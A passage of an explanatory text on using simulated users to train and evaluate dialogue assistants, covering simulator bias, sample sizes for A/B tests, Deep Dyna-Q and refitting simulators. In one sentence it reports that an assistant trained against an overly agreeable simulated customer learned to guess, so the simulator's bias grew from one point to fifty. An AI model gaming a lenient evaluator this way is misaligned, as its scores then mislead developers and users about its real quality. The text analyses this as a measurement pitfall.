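If someone asks an assistant to solve an equation, a program can check the answer and the user may have nothing more to say. Consistent with this, Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulator mattered in creative writing but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The shop's task has elements of both, because a program can check the final order but the assistant will get it right only if the customer mentions Friday.

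An easy way to measure how much the user matters is to keep the assistant fixed and swap the simulated user. Phan and colleagues did this on τ-bench, where their agent completed 47.6% of the tasks when a small pretrained model played the customer and 84.4% when a leading commercial model did. The success rate with real people was 63.6%, which only a test with people could have shown. Simulators trained for the purpose produced success rates within 10.3 points of that figure, while every off-the-shelf model was off by at least 14.9 points.

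### Bias and noise

A measured success rate can be wrong because of noise (chance variation in a limited number of conversations) or bias (a consistent error in how the simulator behaves). Running more conversations reduces the noise but not the bias.

In the τ-bench study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the agent succeeded 77.8% of the time with the most favourable simulator and 63.6% of the time with people, so the simulator's bias was 14.2 points. The standard error, the typical size of the noise, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate *p* and *n* independent conversations. For twelve live conversations, it is √(0.636 × 0.364/12), or 13.9 points. The table gives the typical error from each source, combining bias and noise as √(bias² + standard error²).

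| Conversations | Typical error, live | Typical error, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13.9 points | 18.6 points |
| 100 | 4.8 points | 14.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 14.3 points |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 14.2 points |

Twelve live conversations give a poor estimate, with a 95% margin of about plus or minus 27 points, but no number of conversations with this simulator would give a better one, because its bias would remain. The twelve need to come from different customers, since repeated conversations with one person mostly measure that person. The size of the bias is also uncertain. The human figure comes from 495 conversations, so the true bias could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 18 points. Most of the other simulators in the study were less favourable to the agent.

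The Cambridge restaurant system reached a similar limit in training. Ten times as many simulated dialogues did not make its Gaussian-process policy any more successful with real callers, apparently because the policy had already learned all it usefully could from that simulator. In *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*, Gašić and Young (2014) also tested a slower learning algorithm, whose success rate rose from 87.3% to 91.8% when training increased from 10,000 to 100,000 simulated dialogues.

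Subtracting 14 points from a simulated score is a reasonable correction for the assistant on which the developer measured the bias, but the bias can change as training changes the assistant. With the overly agreeable customer described earlier, the bias grew from one point to fifty as the policy learned to guess.

### How many conversations a small improvement takes

Live conversations become expensive when a developer wants to compare two similar versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

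n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

conversations. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For an improvement from 64% to 67%, this gives 7.85 × 0.4515/0.0009, or about 4,000.

| Improvement from 64% | Live conversations per version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 |
| 5 points | 1,400 |
| 3 points | 4,000 |
| 1 point | 36,000 |

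A shop with 200 conversations a day, split equally between two versions, would need about 40 days, or 8,000 conversations, to detect the three-point improvement. A simulator running at the rate of Suh and colleagues' training runs could produce that many in about six hours. A shop with only a few hundred live conversations should therefore use them to measure how good its assistant is, or to catch a large failure, and use simulation to choose between similar versions.

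### When the bias cancels

Even a heavily biased simulator can rank two versions correctly if the bias is about the same for both. Suppose version A succeeds with 60% of real customers and version B with 63%. If the simulator adds 14 points to each, they score 74% and 77%, and B still leads by 3 points. If it adds 14 points to A but only 10 to B, they score 74% and 73%, and the shop keeps A, the worse version.

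*AutoSim* illustrates how simulation can rank search systems well but still misjudge their quality. Rankings based on its simulator's relevance judgements were similar to those based on judgements from NIST, the US standards agency. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66 in one year's test collection and 0.91 in each of two others. But where real users had found little, a prompted simulator overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 57% of the turns where real users had found nothing relevant, it retrieved a relevant passage. A developer could therefore use simulation to choose the best of several systems and still launch one that fails the users who have the most trouble finding relevant results.

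The bias is most likely to cancel when the two versions behave similarly and neither has trained with that simulator. It is least likely to cancel when a developer uses the training simulator to compare a trained assistant with its starting point. When Suh and colleagues made that comparison, the trained assistant gained 20 points, but people did not prefer it.

The shop needs roughly as many live conversations to show that the simulator's bias differs by less than three points between two versions as it would to measure a three-point improvement directly. It can save effort by reusing past A/B tests. Suppose ten earlier tests had clear winners, and the simulator picks the winner in at least nine. Random guessing would do that about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulator can judge further changes of the same sort, but weak evidence that it can judge a version that talks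 to customers in an entirely new way.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Developers should then report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as they did in simulation.

### Counting the failures

A live test also exposes customers to a new version that may be worse than the old one. If it succeeds three percentage points less often, 4,000 conversations with it produce about 120 additional failures. A ten-point drop would produce 400, but the shop could usually detect it within 400 conversations, after about 40 additional failures. It makes sense to release a new version to a small share of customers first and to decide in advance when to check the results, because checking every day and stopping at the first bad figure would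 raise too many false alarms.

Forty wrongly cancelled orders do much more harm than forty unnecessary questions, so live tests should keep the rule that customers must confirm any change to an order. In a service that advises on medicines, even one experimental mistake may be too many, so developers should vary the advice only in simulation and have a qualified person approve what reaches a patient.

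### Simulation first, live users later

Most products can combine the two sources. The simplest scheme has four steps:

1. Train the assistant in simulation until its score with a different simulator stops rising.
2. Test it with a few hundred people.
3. Release it to a small share of users, with limits on what it can do.
4. Update it on their conversations, run automated tests on each new version, and widen the release if the results hold.

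*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators as a way to improve assistants before real users meet them. Phan and colleagues ran the most extensive recent test of training with a simulator. They trained their simulator on human conversations, froze it, and used it to train an agent in eight environments. They trained another agent with GPT-5.5 as the user. The agent trained with their simulator did better with all nine simulated users that neither agent had encountered in training. Because those nine users were also programs, the result supports moving on to live conversations but can't replace them.

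Simulation can also supply information that a live customer would not. After each of the agent's replies, Phan and colleagues' simulator produces a private thought and its next message. A coach model turns both into short notes about what the user needed, and a copy of the agent that can read the notes scores the original reply token by token. This feedback improved results with all nine test users. The deployed agent sees only the conversation, so the private information cannot leak at that stage. However, like other methods that learn from a better-informed copy, this one may discourage the agent from asking questions, because the copy has less reason to ask them.

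Cursor's five-hour cycle is an example of the fourth step, since Composer learns from users after extensive training in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions for particular organisations. Live conversations have an advantage there because they come from the people the assistant will serve.

### Deep Dyna-Q

A second scheme learns the simulator and the assistant together. Peng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Dyna-Q*, applied it to an assistant that books cinema tickets, building on Richard Sutton's Dyna method from 1990. They first trained a policy and a small user model on recorded human dialogues, of which they had 280. Training then repeated three steps:

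1. The assistant talks to a real user and updates its policy from stored real conversations.
2. The user model trains on the same conversations to predict the user's next act, the reward and whether the dialogue ends.
3. The assistant holds several conversations with the user model and updates its policy again. Peng and colleagues call this step *planning*.

In a trial with people, an assistant that planned with ten simulated conversations for every real one completed 55.6% of tasks after 100 rounds, while one that learned only from real conversations completed none. After 150 rounds, the figures were 64.2% and 40.8%. Each figure is an average of just two training runs.

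For planning to help, the user model has to keep learning. In a larger experiment, where a separate simulator stood in for real users, an assistant without planning reached 64.8% after 300 rounds. Planning with a frozen user model gave 64.1%, and planning with an updated one gave 78.4%. Ten times as many conversations with the stand-in users gave 83.6%, so planning with the updated model achieved nearly three-quarters of the gain from the extra conversations.

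Peng and colleagues had to reduce planning late in training, because poor simulated conversations hurt an assistant that was already good. In *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q*, Su, Li and colleagues (2018) replaced this safeguard with a filter. A discriminator estimated the probability that each simulated conversation was real, and the assistant trained only on those it scored between 0.45 and 0.55, which it could not tell from real ones. The main experiment again used stand-in users instead of people.

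| Training | Round 100 | Round 200 | Round 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in users only | 44.7% | 70.0% | 78.7% |
| With planning, frozen user model | 34.7% | 24.0% | 0% |
| With planning, updated user model | 57.3% | 55.3% | 48.0% |
| With planning, updated model and filter | 63.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

The filter prevented the collapse, but by round 300 the assistant that had never planned was ahead of the other three. Each figure comes from only 150 test dialogues, so differences of a few points mean little. Even so, the pattern fits the calculation above. Simulated practice helps most while the assistant knows little, and the bias it introduces starts to matter once the assistant is good. In the main setting, the trial with people used assistants from round 100, when the filtered version was ahead, so it could not show the later reversal.

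These assistants chose among a limited set of dialogue acts, and their user models were tiny networks. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of the second step is retraining the fine-tuned simulator.

### Refitting the simulator

Suh and colleagues propose, but did not test, a cycle in which the developer releases the improved assistant, collects new conversations, retrains the simulator on them and then trains the assistant again. The new conversations give the simulator examples of how people respond to the assistant's changed behaviour, and they also reflect changes in the users themselves.

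The shop should record which version of the assistant took part in each conversation and set aside some customers for testing, keeping all of each customer's conversations on the same side of the split. When the simulator is clearly worse at predicting recent customers than earlier ones, the shop should refit it.

Refitting can also copy errors. The look-ahead bias that Tennenholtz and colleagues describe comes from the assistant in the logs, so a simulator refitted on logs from five versions could pick up five such biases. Refitting can also hide changes that the assistant has caused in its users. If customers have learned from it not to expect delivery by Friday, a simulator refitted to their messages will treat low expectations as normal, and the next assistant will have no incentive to look for a courier. Keeping some conversations from customers new to the assistant gives the shop a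 baseline.

### Sources and warning signs

| Situation | Recommended source of conversations | Sign that the choice is failing |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answer and the user adds little | Recorded requests with an automatic check | Success changes a lot when a different simulated user takes over |
| Users' reactions matter, and live conversations are scarce | A simulator fine-tuned on real users, then a test with people | Scores rise with the training simulator but not with another one or with people |
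| Two similar versions need comparing | Simulation for many tasks, people for a smaller set | The order of the versions depends on who plays the user |
| Live conversations are plentiful and mistakes are cheap | Simulation first, then frequent live updates | The reward rises while complaints increase or fewer users keep the results |
| Mistakes are costly or irreversible | Simulation and recorded conversations, with human approval of live actions | Staff reject or reverse a growing share of the assistant's actions |
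| Users or products change quickly | A simulator refitted to fresh logs | The simulator predicts recent customers worse than earlier ones |
| The assistant could change what users want | Live conversations with follow-up weeks later, plus simulated users whose goals can move | Ratings improve at the end of conversations, but fewer customers return |
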